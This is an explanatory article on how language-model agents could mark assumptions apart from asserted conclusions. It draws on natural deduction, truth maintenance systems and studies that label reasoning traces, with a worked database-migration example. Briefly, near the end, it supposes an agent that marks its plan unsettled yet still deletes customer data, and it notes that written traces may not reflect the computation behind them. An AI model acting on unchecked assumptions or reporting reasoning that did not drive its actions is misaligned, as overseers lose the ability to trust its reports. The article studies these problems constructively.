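# Separating Tentative Assumptions from Asserted Conclusions in the Reasoning of Language-Model Agents

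## What separates an assumption from a conclusion

A reasoning model is a language model that learned in training to write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, often keeping notes between steps. Both write text that mixes claims they have established, by reading a file or doing a calculation, with claims they are only trying out. Researchers want to know whether the text reliably shows which claims are which, how an agent could treat the two differently, and how far the text reflects the process that produces the answer.

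Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's customer database and must run a migration, which changes how the database stores its records. The migration script will merge two columns, first_name and last_name, into a single full_name column and then delete the old ones. The agent has run the script without errors on the test system, a copy that engineers use to try things out. It has not looked at the layout of the live database, which the shop depends on, but assumes that the test and live systems have the same structure. It plans to start the migration at two in the morning.

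The agent has observed only the test system. To conclude that "the migration will work on the live system", it must assume that the two systems have the same structure, and its only reason for assuming this is that test systems usually resemble the systems they copy.

The same sentence, "the live database has the same structure as the test one", can play several roles in the agent's reasoning. It is a supposition if the agent adopts it for the sake of argument, whether or not it believes the sentence is true, such as to work out which columns the script would affect if the structures matched. It is a hypothesis if the agent puts it forward to test it, for example by listing the live columns and comparing them. It is a guess if the agent adopts it because the job needs an answer and the evidence doesn't settle one, perhaps because its login cannot read the live layout and the maintenance window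 closes at three. It is an asserted conclusion if the agent puts it forward as established and is ready to act on it. "Assumption" covers suppositions, hypotheses and guesses, because all three are premises in use that nobody has established.

Philosophers have long separated a sentence's content from what a speaker does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces the idea to Gottlob Frege, who distinguished entertaining a thought from judging it true. Someone who asserts "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" says "it is raining" without asserting it. Similarly, if the agent's trace contains the sentence "the structures match", a reader cannot tell from that sentence alone whether the agent has found this out or is still working under a "suppose" from six lines earlier. The reader needs a word or label that marks the claim as an assumption,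 and needs to know which later sentences it covers.

### Supposing is not believing weakly

Suppositions and conclusions can't be ranked on a single scale of confidence, as proof by contradiction shows. To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, adds 1 to it, and gets a larger number, which contradicts the supposition. The mathematician never thought it even slightly likely that a largest number existed.

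A hedge such as "probably" or "I think" makes a claim less confident but doesn't turn it into an assumption. An agent that says "The structures probably match" is still making a claim, which counts against it if the structures turn out to differ. If the agent says "Suppose the structures match", it claims nothing about the live database, so it can't turn out to be wrong. However, everything it derives from the supposition depends on it, and the agent has to keep track of that dependence until it closes the supposition.

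In 1934, Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently described systems of natural deduction, which provide a way of tracking assumptions in a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) describes Jaśkowski's version, in which the reasoner marks a supposition's scope by drawing a box around everything that follows from it. Here is a five-line proof about the migration, where S stands for "the live database has the test database's structure", F for "the live database has a first_name column" and L for "the live database has a last_name column".

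| Line | Formula | Where it comes from | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (F ∧ L) | Premise: if the structures match, the live database has both columns | Outside the box |
| 2 | S | Assumption, which opens the box | Inside |
| 3 | F ∧ L | Lines 1 and 2 | Inside |
| 4 | L | Line 3 | Inside |
| 5 | S → L | Lines 2 to 4, closing the box | Outside |

The move to line 5 discharges the assumption. The agent stops supposing S and keeps the conditional that if the structures match, the live database has a last_name column. Given line 1, this conditional holds whether or not the structures match. Line 4 depends on S, and under Jaśkowski's rule no formula inside a closed box may justify a line outside it. An agent that copied line 4 into its notes as "the live database has a last_name column" would record a consequence of a supposition as a fact, though every formula in the proof would still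 look correct.

The agent can also close the box by deriving a contradiction inside it. If it queries the live database and finds no last_name column, it can bring that observation, ¬L, inside the box, where it contradicts line 4. Negation introduction then allows the agent to close the box and write ¬S outside, which means that the structures differ. This is proof by contradiction, as in the earlier example about whole numbers. If the query does find the column, the agent has not proved S. S has passed one test, but the live database could still differ in some other table.

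In a formal proof, boxes show where each supposition begins and ends, even when one is nested inside another. English prose has many ways to introduce a supposition ("suppose", "say", "what if") but no reliable way to mark where it ends. An agent could instead track suppositions by attaching a support set to each claim, which lists what the claim rests on.

### What an assertion commits a speaker to

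Someone who asserts a claim takes on obligations to other people, not just to the rest of the argument as with a supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two main accounts of these obligations. C. S. Peirce, and later William Alston, held that someone who asserts a claim accepts that they can be blamed if it proves false. Robert Brandom focused instead on the conversation that follows, in which the speaker must defend the claim against legitimate challenges and hearers may assert whatever follows from it. John MacFarlane added that the speaker can avoid defending the claim only by passing the challenge to someone whose testimony it relied on or by withdrawing the claim.

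Brandom's account suits a software agent better than Peirce's, because asking a language model for its grounds is practical, while blaming it accomplishes little. Suppose the agent reports to an engineer that the two structures match. The engineer may ask for evidence, and the agent should be able to provide some, such as a comparison of the two column lists. Another program may read the report and build on it. The agent itself should no longer treat the question as open. Philosophers dispute whether a language model can really assert anything, but the account applies as long as the people and programs downstream treat the claim as established.

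Asking "How do you know?" is also a rough way to tell conclusions from assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that the question suits someone who asserts that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy, but not someone who only conjectures it. Asking it about the agent's guess would miss the point, since the agent never claimed to know. It would be better to ask what the agent will do if the guess is wrong.

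An agent can withdraw a claim without denying it. If it learns that its column list was a month old, it should stop relying on "the structures match", but the list's age is not evidence that the structures differ.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which a person can suppose for the sake of argument but cannot sensibly assert. The models mostly recognised that asserting such sentences is odd, and they judged the words far more acceptable when the speaker was only reading them aloud. However, they appeared to apply a remembered rule about the paradox rather than reason about what the speaker believes.

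### Accepting a claim for a purpose

The agent's attitude toward its guess is what philosophers call acceptance, which doesn't quite fit any of the attitudes described so far. The agent will act on the guess at two in the morning, so it is more than a supposition, but the agent doesn't assert that the structures match and may not even believe it. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither belief nor mere supposition or pretence.

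In one of his cases, someone planning a building project has only a range of likely prices from each contractor. To decide whether there is enough money, the planner assumes that every bill will come in at the top of its range. If offered a bet on the actual total, the same planner would reason from a different figure. In another case, a soldier who doubts that he will survive the day still plans his tour of the battlefield assuming he will be there, because he could not plan at all otherwise.

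L. Jonathan Cohen developed a similar idea. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, by Soter, reports his view that to accept something is to adopt "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it as a premise. A person can choose a policy, whereas belief mostly just happens in response to evidence. Acceptance is also all or nothing, while belief comes in degrees. Soter's example is a lawyer who accepts a client's innocence in the courtroom while believing, on the evidence, that the client is guilty. Accepting the claim implies no particular level of confidence in it and doesn't change the lawyer's belief. The lawyer has to keep that belief from having its usual influence on what to say and do, which Soter considers the core of acceptance.

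Belief without acceptance also occurs, and this may be the more important case for agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief retells Bratman's example of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but doesn't accept that it is until they have checked, because a fall would do so much harm. Similarly, an agent that puts the chance of a shared structure at 95 percent might accept the match when estimating how long the migration will take, but not when deciding whether to delete two columns of customers' names, because a mistake there would do more harm.

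Paglieri argues in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition* that Bratman's kind of acceptance is not a basic attitude, though he keeps another kind, which he develops from what it is to accept an "if … then" statement. On his analysis, the planner believes that high bills are possible but unlikely, and wants to avoid financial trouble. That belief and that goal explain the caution without a third attitude. He allows that "acceptance" might serve as shorthand for such a combination of beliefs and goals, but doubts its value because nobody has said precisely which combinations count.

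Paglieri's analysis may well be right as an account of the human mind, but an agent's designer can stipulate what a label such as "accepted" means. It could mean that the agent will use a particular claim for a particular task until a specified check. Without some such shorthand, the agent would have to carry a probability and a list of possible harms through every step that used the premise. The analysis still usefully warns that a bare label hides the beliefs and goals behind it, and someone reading the agent's notes later may need both.

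Acceptance also makes an agent's final report harder to interpret. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict states what its members believe or what they accept, and raises the same question about assertions in general. An agent that reports "Safe to migrate" may have found that the live database is safe to migrate, or it may only have decided to proceed as if it were.

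### Reasoning traces, and three questions about them

Most of a reasoning trace is unfinished thinking, so even a flat statement in it may be tentative. Julia Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* distinguishes terminal attitudes, which a person forms as the conclusion of reasoning, from transitional ones, which a person forms provisionally along the way. "So the structures match", halfway down a trace, may be transitional in this sense, and the model may drop it two paragraphs later. The risk of mistaking an assumption for a conclusion grows when an agent works for hours and condenses its earlier text into notes, because "Assume for now that live matches test" can easily shrink to "live matches test".

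Outsiders cannot always read a model's full reasoning trace. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can see the whole trace, and DeepSeek also showed full traces to users of its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI withheld the raw trace of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and gave users a summary instead. Anthropic displayed the full trace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then began summarising long traces for Claude 4 that May. Google also switched its Gemini models to summaries that month. This seriously limits the study of assumptions, because a summary can omit small words such as "suppose".

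People who ask whether a trace is trustworthy often run together three questions that can have different answers for the same piece of text.

A reader with the full trace can often tell whether the text marks the claim as an assumption. Unstated assumptions are harder to identify. If the agent takes the shared structure for granted and writes nothing about it, there is no sentence to mark.

Wording that matches a model's confidence can still fail to mark an assumption. Checking the match requires a measure of confidence that does not depend on the wording, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Suppose an agent writes "the structures match" without having checked, and its measured confidence is 97 percent. The wording suits the confidence, but the reader still mistakes an assumption for a finding. "Assuming the structures match" would mark the assumption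 correctly whether the measured confidence was 97 percent or 30 percent.

A trace is faithful to the degree that its text reflects the computation that produces the answer, and reading alone cannot establish this. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the traces they read as behaviour and not, on their own, as evidence of mechanism. An agent might write down the shared structure as a hypothesis, list the live columns, note that they match, and run the migration. It has marked the assumption correctly, and its confidence may be justified. But if the model would have run the migration whatever the list showed, the check made no difference to the decision, and an engineer who concluded from the trace that a mismatch would have stopped the agent would be wrong.

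## How an agent can track assumptions without many parallel worlds

The migration agent doesn't know whether the live database matches the test one. It could work out a complete plan for each possibility, but every further yes-or-no question would double the number of plans. AI researchers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s and built truth maintenance systems, which record what each claim rests on so that a program can give up one assumption without redoing the rest of its work. Shapiro (1998) points out in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* that no such program can guarantee that what it stores is true, which is why some researchers prefer the term "belief revision".

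### Doyle's system: a reason for every belief

Jon Doyle described the most influential early truth maintenance system in 1979. It records the inferences drawn by a separate part of the reasoning program, the problem solver. Each claim is either "in", meaning the program currently believes it, or "out", meaning it doesn't. A claim needs at least one valid justification to be in.

As de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, the simplest kind of justification has two lists of claims. It is valid when the program believes every claim on the first list (the "inlist") and none on the second (the "outlist"). The outlist lets a program believe something because it has no evidence against it.

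The justification for the agent's guess about the live database would have "engineers copied the test system from the live one" on its inlist and "someone has found a difference between the two" on its outlist. While nobody has found a difference, the guess is in, and so is "the live database has a last_name column", which the agent derived from it. If an engineer then reports a difference, the claim on the outlist becomes in and the guess loses its justification. The system marks the guess out, then uses its records to find the claims that depended on it and marks those out too, unless they have another valid justification.

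Marking a claim out withdraws it without denying it, so the live database may still have a last_name column.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support, in which two claims justify each other and neither has any other basis. An agent that keeps notes can easily make this mistake. It might write "structures match" in its notes, then later read the note and count it as evidence for the guess that produced it.

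Recorded justifications also make it easier to recover from contradictions. Shapiro imagines a program that has accepted a hundred assertions when the next one produces a contradiction. If the program undoes its work in reverse order, it has to retract the hundredth assertion and try again, then the ninety-ninth, and so on. If it has kept its justifications, it can trace the contradiction back to the assumptions that caused it and retract one of those. Deciding which assumption to retract is harder. One of the systems Shapiro describes showed the user all the candidates, and another relied on the user to rank claims by importance.

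### De Kleer's system: every set of assumptions that would do

Doyle's system holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. Johan de Kleer found this too restrictive for diagnosing faults in electronic circuits. His program assumed that every component worked, predicted the circuit's behavior, and compared the predictions with measurements. Since some component was broken, the predictions eventually contradicted one another, and the program needed to keep the contradictory predictions side by side to choose the next measurement.

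De Kleer's 1986 system gives each claim a label that lists every minimal set of assumptions from which the claim follows. It separately records "nogoods", which are sets of assumptions that lead to a contradiction. A claim holds under a combination of assumptions if the combination includes at least one of the sets in the claim's label. Switching between combinations takes little computation because the system only has to check this.

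One of de Kleer's examples has five assumptions, A to E. The equation x + y = 1 follows from A and B, or from B, C and D. The equation x = 1 follows from A and C, or from D and E. The system has already recorded that A, B and E cannot all be true. When the problem solver infers y = 0 from the two equations, the system computes the label for y = 0 by combining each set of assumptions for one equation with each set for the other.

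| Set for x + y = 1 | Set for x = 1 | Combined set | What the system does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Keeps it |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | Drops it, because it includes the nogood {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | Drops it, because {A, B, C} is already enough |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Keeps it |

If a program can adopt or leave out each of n independent assumptions, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Five assumptions give 32, and 20 give 1,048,576.

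De Kleer's system rarely has to examine most of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of n assumptions. A claim that follows from a set of assumptions also follows from any larger consistent set that contains it, so the system stores only the minimal sets for each claim. A single small nogood, which is a set of assumptions known to be contradictory, rules out every combination that includes it. De Kleer considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, and argued that it is quite hard to construct a problem that triggers the worst case, in which the system must consider every combination.

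The worst case is a more serious problem for a language-model agent that explores each combination in prose, because it has to generate new text for every one. The system also does more than the migration agent needs, which is one answer about one database by two in the morning. De Kleer designed the system to find all the solutions to a problem, and making it look for fewer takes extra work.

### A lighter design

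An agent in this position can use five simpler parts instead. The design below combines elements of the older systems with recent proposals for agents, and is not itself a published system.

The agent keeps one current context, the set of assumptions it is relying on. It doesn't maintain a second version of the world in which those assumptions are false.

The agent labels each claim in its notes as an observation, supposition, hypothesis, guess, derived claim or asserted conclusion. The label records how the agent came to use the claim, regardless of how confident the agent is in it. The agent may relabel a derived claim as an asserted conclusion only when the claim no longer rests on any open assumption.

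Each claim also has a support set. For an observation or an assumption, the set contains only that claim. A derived claim's set combines the support sets of its premises, a rule that Shapiro describes in an earlier system called SNeBR. The agent merges sets once per inference. If its notes contain 500 claims and 20 assumptions, the support sets contain at most 10,000 references to those assumptions in total, which is far less to track than a million separate worlds.

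The agent should write the support set down as soon as it draws the inference. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate why in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, using an agent that publishes software. A library passes the agent's check because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because a signing key is valid. Many sessions later, a security notice announces that the key has been revoked. The notice doesn't mention the library, and neither does it come with any link between the library and the key, so the agent has nothing to connect them when a user asks it to publish the library. The agent could easily have recorded the connection during the original check, when it was considering the library, the model and the key together.

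When an assumption or observation fails, the agent removes it from the current context and marks every claim whose support set includes it as unsettled. Wang and colleagues also treat such claims as unsettled rather than false. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep a single map of what each claim in a conversation depends on. They prove that a program can find every claim that depends directly or indirectly on a withdrawn one in time proportional to the size of the map, without calling a language model.

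The agent keeps a record of the claims it has withdrawn. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to the memory of language-model agents, observes that an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past. An engineer who asks on Friday why the agent planned a migration on Tuesday needs to see what the agent believed then. If several assumptions together produced a contradiction, the agent also records that set as a nogood so it won't combine them again.

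Finally, if claim C rests on assumption A, the agent tells people "if A, then C". This applies the discharge step of natural deduction to a message. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, similarly proposes that an agent's output include the assumptions it made when interpreting the request. In Zhang's scheme, an agent can avoid responsibility for part of a claim only by claiming less. For example, an agent that has seen 100 rows of a longer result, and doesn't know the total, can say "at least 100" but not "100".

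### The migration, before and after

Suppose the agent's login cannot read the live database's layout, so the agent has to assume that it matches the test database's. The agent also assumes that customers won't change their records during the maintenance window, since few people shop at that hour. At half past one, an engineer with wider access sends a list of the live columns, which has "surname" where the test database has "last_name".

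| Entry | Claim | Type | Support set | Before the list | After the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | The script ran without errors on the test system | Observation | O1 | Holds | Holds |
| O2 | The test database has a last_name column | Observation | O2 | Holds | Holds |
| S | The live database has the test database's structure | Guess | S | In use | Refuted |
| Q | No customer record will change between two and three | Guess | Q | In use | In use |
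| C1 | The live database has a last_name column | Derived | O2, S | Holds if S | Refuted |
| C2 | The script will run without errors on the live system | Derived | O1, S | Holds if S | Unsettled |
| C3 | The migration won't overwrite a customer's changes | Derived | Q | Holds if Q | Holds if Q |
| C4 | The migration can safely start at two | Derived | O1, S, Q | Holds if S and Q | Unsettled |
| O3 | The live database has a surname column and no last_name column | Observation | O3 | Not yet recorded | Holds |

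Before the list arrives, the agent can report, "If the live database has the test structure and no customer record changes between two and three, the migration can safely start at two." The agent must include both conditions because both guesses are in C4's support set.

The new observation contradicts C1, which followed from O2 and S. Since the agent has no reason to doubt what it saw on the test system, it gives up S. C2 and C4 become unsettled because S is in their support sets, while C3 is unaffected. The agent can now infer that a script that reads last_name will fail on a database without that column. This new claim rests on O3 and the text of the script, not on the withdrawal of C2.

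If the engineer had told the agent only that nobody had synchronised the two systems since the spring, the agent would have lost its reason for S without learning that S was false. S, C1, C2 and C4 would then all be unsettled.

If instead the engineer had sent a full comparison showing no differences, the agent could have replaced S with that comparison in every support set. C2 would then depend only on observations. C4 would still depend on Q.

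### What an assumption may and may not do

In this design, an agent may use an assumption as a premise, since an agent that could reason only from observations would often be unable to plan. The agent may also check an assumption, and the support sets help it decide which to check first. In the table, S supports three of the four derived claims and Q supports two, so comparing the structures would settle more claims.

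An agent may not store an assumption in long-term memory as a fact without other support. Wang and colleagues enforce a strict version of this rule. Their memory-writing program records that an item passed only when the verification tool has returned that result, not when the program has inferred that the item should pass. The migration agent can still save S if it saves the label "guess" with it.

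The agent must also state the assumption behind any conclusion it reports that depends on one. Reports last longer than the conversation that produced them, and readers may have no other way to find out what a claim depended on. In Zhang's running example, an agent answers a question about a set of accounts, someone later corrects an error in the underlying data, and the saved answer then appears in a fraud report.

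The agent also may not take an irreversible action based on an assumption alone. In the migration, only deleting the old columns is irreversible, so the agent could rely on its guess to create and fill the new column, and leave the old ones in place until someone has compared the results. Before deleting them, it would need either a check of the live structure or approval from someone who has seen the condition.

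Deciding which actions are reversible takes some care. Zhang warns that a rollback may restore a database without restoring the files, caches and outside services that the agent also changed. If the shop has already emailed customers with their names garbled, restoring a backup won't recall those emails.

### Where the design fails

The main flaw of a single merged support set is that it can lead the agent to withdraw a claim it still has good reason to believe. Suppose a nightly program had successfully read customers' last names from the last_name column of the live database. The agent would then have two independent reasons for C1, the program's log and the guess that the structures match. If it merges them into one support set and then loses its reason for S, it withdraws C1, even though the log alone is enough to support it. Doyle's system would keep C1 because it looks for another valid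 justification before marking a claim out. De Kleer's would also keep it because it never merges alternative sets.

This error is on the cautious side and usually leads to one unnecessary check, although that check could make the agent miss a one-hour maintenance window. To avoid the error, the agent could give each independent argument for a claim its own entry and keep the claim while at least one entry stands. When a speaker reasserts an abandoned claim, He and colleagues similarly give the new assertion its own record, with its own support. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) suggests rechecking claims after a change, since some will still have other justifications.

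Separate entries bring back some of the bookkeeping that the design was meant to avoid. A conclusion with ten premises, each with two independent supports, could have up to 1,024 support sets. An outside program can avoid this by storing only the links between claims, as Doyle's does, and tracing them when something changes. The agent then can no longer see at a glance everything a claim depends on.

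The design also handles rival assumptions poorly, such as that the live database matches the test system or that it still has last year's layout. A system with one context can't examine two incompatible solutions together, which de Kleer calls the "single-state problem". The agent can partly get around this by supposing one layout, working out what follows, closing the supposition, and then doing the same for the other, which leaves it with two conditionals to compare. This is manageable for two or three rivals, but for a fault with a dozen possible causes, the agent would do better to call a program that works like de Kleer's.

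The design cannot track assumptions that the agent doesn't record. For example, the agent may assume that the live server runs the same version of the database software as the test server, without writing this down. If the versions differ, there is no entry to withdraw, and C2 stays in the notes. Wang and colleagues point out that a missing link leaves an outdated verdict in force, while an unnecessary link only causes an unnecessary check. A short support set can therefore mislead a reader, because the claim may be well founded or the agent may have failed to record its premises.

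### Why not give each claim a probability?

An agent could instead attach numbers to each claim. Falkenhainer's *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (1986) replaces Doyle's "in" and "out" labels with two numbers, one for how strongly the evidence supports a claim and one for how strongly it counts against it. The two can add up to less than 1, and the remainder represents how much the evidence leaves open.

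In this system, each independent piece of evidence adds support to a claim. If two sources support a claim to degrees a and c, and nothing counts against it, the combined support is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c), so two sources at 0.8 give 0.96. If one of them fails, the system subtracts its contribution, leaving the claim with the other source's 0.8.

Probabilities also show risks that support sets don't. If a plan rests on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36 percent. A support set would only list the 20 assumptions. Almeida and Casals (2026), in their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, likewise consider yes-or-no acceptance too coarse for many applications.

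However, a number can't replace the type label. Falkenhainer's system treats a claim as true once its support passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an agent that gave S a support of 0.95 would treat its guess as a fact. A support number is even less suitable for marking a supposition in a proof by contradiction, because the reasoner may be certain that the supposition is false.

An agent that attaches numbers to its claims still needs to record dependencies. Falkenhainer's system stores the links between claims because it needs them to work out what to subtract when the evidence changes. It also doesn't allow circular support, which would let a claim strengthen itself. An agent could make a related mistake by reading two notes based on the same test run and combining them as if they were independent. The notes' support sets would reveal the mistake, since both sets would contain O1.

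Calculating the probabilities can also be slow. Almeida and Casals report that in Judea Pearl's networks, which represent how the probability of each claim depends on others, updating takes time proportional to the size of the network if at most one path connects any two claims. In other networks, the time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

The two approaches work well together. The agent could put rough probabilities on its assumptions and keep labels and support sets for everything. If it gives S a probability of 0.95 and Q a probability of 0.9, the chance that both are true is at least 0.85, whether or not they are independent. That may be high enough to book the maintenance window, but not to delete customers' names.

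### What the design needs from a model

In the older systems, the problem solver passed every inference to the truth maintenance system, which guaranteed that the record matched the reasoning. Nothing guarantees this for a language model, so the design works only if the model meets four requirements.

An agent has to mark its assumptions, or write clearly enough for another program to mark them. In a study by He and colleagues, models labelled each turn of a conversation with operations such as "observe", "hypothesize" and "revise". On a 13-turn debugging discussion, Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels, while a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.59.

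The model also has to record what each claim depends on, which is harder to automate than withdrawing claims afterward. *PACMI* relies on annotations for its dependency links and leaves extracting them from ordinary text to future work.

The model has to stop using a withdrawn claim and any plan it built on that claim. Changing C4 to "unsettled" achieves little if the sentence "the migration can safely start at two" is still in the reasoning trace and the model keeps relying on it.

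Finally, the agent's notes have to affect what it does. An agent might mark S as refuted and C4 as unsettled, as in the table, and still delete the columns at two o'clock because something other than its notes determined the decision.

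## What annotators find in the text of reasoning traces

Annotators can check whether models mark their assumptions by reading their traces and labeling every step. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed labeling scheme that turns a trace into a graph. A step is usually one sentence, but annotators split a sentence when its parts serve different functions, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." Arrows run from earlier steps to the later ones that build on them, carry them out or comment on them.

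The scheme has eight labels for a model's steps. The most common is Reasoning, which covers calculations and inferences from earlier steps. In Planning steps the model says what comes next, and in Reflection steps it comments on what came before ("This seems off"). A Fact comes from the model's general knowledge, a Restatement repeats something already in the text, and an Example illustrates a general point. The other two labels, Assumption and Conclusion, matter most here. Another 14 labels describe the arrows between steps, such as "infer" for a premise that leads to a result.

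Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces on mathematics, physics and chemistry by hand, about 2,100 steps in total. Two people labelled each trace separately. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.885 for the steps and 0.919 for the arrows, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most disagreements about steps were over whether to label a step Reasoning or something else.

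The team then used Google's Gemini models to label 1,260 traces, containing 247,700 steps, from five models released in 2024 and 2025. Three were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two were not (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3). The tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debate topics. Compared with the human labels, Gemini's labels scored 0.865 out of 1 for steps but only 0.646 for arrows, so findings that depend on the arrows are less reliable.

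### How an assumption appears in the graph

Lee and colleagues define an Assumption as "A premise marked as not necessarily true, scoping the nodes that depend on it." In their annotation guide, assumptions include guesses about uncertain facts, such as a chemical measurement that the model can't look up, and suppositions that open a case or a proof by contradiction. A Conclusion is an answer that the model asserts, excluding any answer that still depends on an assumption. The scheme thus separates the two by their role in the argument, regardless of the model's confidence.

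Several of the guide's examples come from a proof that no perfect square has the form 4n + 3. Here is how a short version of that proof would look in the graph.

| Step | Text | Label | Arrows into the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose, for contradiction, that m² = 4n + 3 for some whole numbers m and n | Assumption | None |
| 2 | Case 1: m is even, so m = 2k | Assumption | "Decompose" from 1 |
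| 3 | Then m² = 4k², which leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4 | Reasoning | "Infer" from 2 |
| 4 | Case 2: m is odd, so m = 2k + 1 | Assumption | "Proceed" from 2 |
| 5 | Then m² = 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves remainder 1 | Reasoning | "Infer" from 4 |
| 6 | So no perfect square has the form 4n + 3 | Reasoning | "Infer" from 3 and 5, "attack" from 1 |

Lee and colleagues use the "attack" arrow, which runs from an assumption to the step that refutes it, to find proofs by contradiction. They use the "proceed" arrow between steps 2 and 4 to find searches, in which a model assumes one possibility at a time.

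The arrows don't show exactly where an assumption stops applying. Step 6 holds without any assumption, but someone who followed the arrows from step 2 to step 6 might think it held only for even numbers. The scheme also has no arrow for the other way of closing a supposition, which is to keep the conditional "if S, then L".

Assumptions made up 2.8 percent of the steps in the machine-labelled traces, or about 6,900 steps, five to six per trace. Lee and colleagues found 161 contradiction patterns and 2,514 search patterns, which together covered 41.9 percent of the Assumption steps. Proof by contradiction, the textbook use of a supposition, was therefore much rarer in these traces than working through cases.

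The overall labelling score is weak evidence that the 2.8 percent figure is accurate, because a labeller that missed every Assumption could still get about 97 percent of steps right. The figure also leaves out many hypotheses. Under the guide, "It seems that the provided numbers are all prime numbers" counts as Reasoning, even if the model goes on to test it, and a Fact that begins with "I think" is still a Fact. This fits the difference between hedging a claim and supposing it, but anyone counting every tentative claim would need to add these steps.

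### Claims that models later abandon

Models also comment on their steps after writing them. In the mathematics and science traces of the three reasoning models, 78.1 percent of the steps a model endorsed were correct, compared with 66.2 percent of those it doubted and 45.6 percent of those it rejected. The comments are therefore some evidence of whether a step is correct, although almost half of the rejections were mistaken.

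The size of this effect depends on which model labels the steps. Gemini judged which steps were correct, and when the researchers checked 153 of the errors it reported, they disagreed with 30. They also had GPT-5.1 relabel DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces. With Gemini's labels, endorsed steps were correct 29 percentage points more often than rejected ones, but with GPT-5.1's labels the gap was 15 points.

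These comments come too late to serve as markers. If an agent writes "the structures match" and adds "wait, I'm not sure" three sentences later, a program that copies the first sentence into the agent's notes records an unqualified claim.

Most wrong steps did not lead to a wrong answer. On average across the three reasoning models and two subjects, 79.6 percent of wrong steps had no chain of arrows to a final answer, 6.0 percent led to an answer that was still correct, and 14.4 percent led to a wrong one. The share with no chain to an answer ranged from 63.9 percent for GPT-oss on mathematics to 89.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems.

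Lee and colleagues checked 30 of these unconnected errors by hand. The model had dropped 12 when it switched to another approach and explicitly corrected another 10. Only three followed from an assumption that the model had rejected. Of the remaining five, two were irrelevant facts and three were connected by an arrow that the labeller had missed. The sample is small, but it suggests that models drop many more claims by switching approaches than by rejecting a marked assumption.

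### Written links and measured links

An arrow in the graph means that a reader judged one step to depend on another. To see whether the model's computation has the same dependencies, Lee and colleagues used Thought Anchors, a method that hides one step from the model and measures how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change. They ran it on QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B.

The measured dependencies predicted the arrows little better than guessing that each step depends on the few steps just before it. The team examined 30 pairs of steps that had very strong measured dependencies but no arrow between them. Only 23.3 percent of these pairs should have had an arrow, so labelling errors can't account for most of the mismatch.

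This means that a support set compiled by reading a trace lists what a claim appears to rest on, and the model may have relied on something else. The written argument may still represent the computation accurately, since hiding a step may mostly affect nearby text because nearby words influence wording, whatever the logic.

### Other schemes for labelling traces

Most other schemes have no category for assumptions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) divides a trace into four stages, in which the model defines the problem, works out a first answer in a "bloom" cycle, reconsiders it in "reconstruction" cycles and settles on a final answer. The researchers had GPT-4o label 400 of DeepSeek-R1's traces this way and inspected the results.

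This scheme captures assumptions only when the model reconsiders them. In one example, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and "half that much" white fibre. DeepSeek-R1 takes "that much" to mean the blue fibre, gets three bolts, and then repeatedly checks whether the phrase could mean something else. Marjanović and colleagues call this repetition "rumination". Their labels show that the model returned to its interpretation, but not which sentence introduced it or which results depended on it.

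*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) sorts steps into informative, repetitive and irrelevant ones. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) classifies traces by whether they use formal or everyday reasoning, and its annotators often disagreed. Even after relabelling, their agreement on a reasoning model's traces was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The high agreement on *ReasoningFlow*'s labels therefore may not extend to other labels.

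Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) have a category for assumptions that is closer to natural deduction than Lee and colleagues' version is. They study traces in which models solve grid puzzles such as Sudoku and Tents, where the solver places tents next to trees without letting any two tents touch. GPT-5.2 extracts each claim and separately labels its status (stated, derived or tentative) and its scope (the main line of reasoning or a numbered branch).

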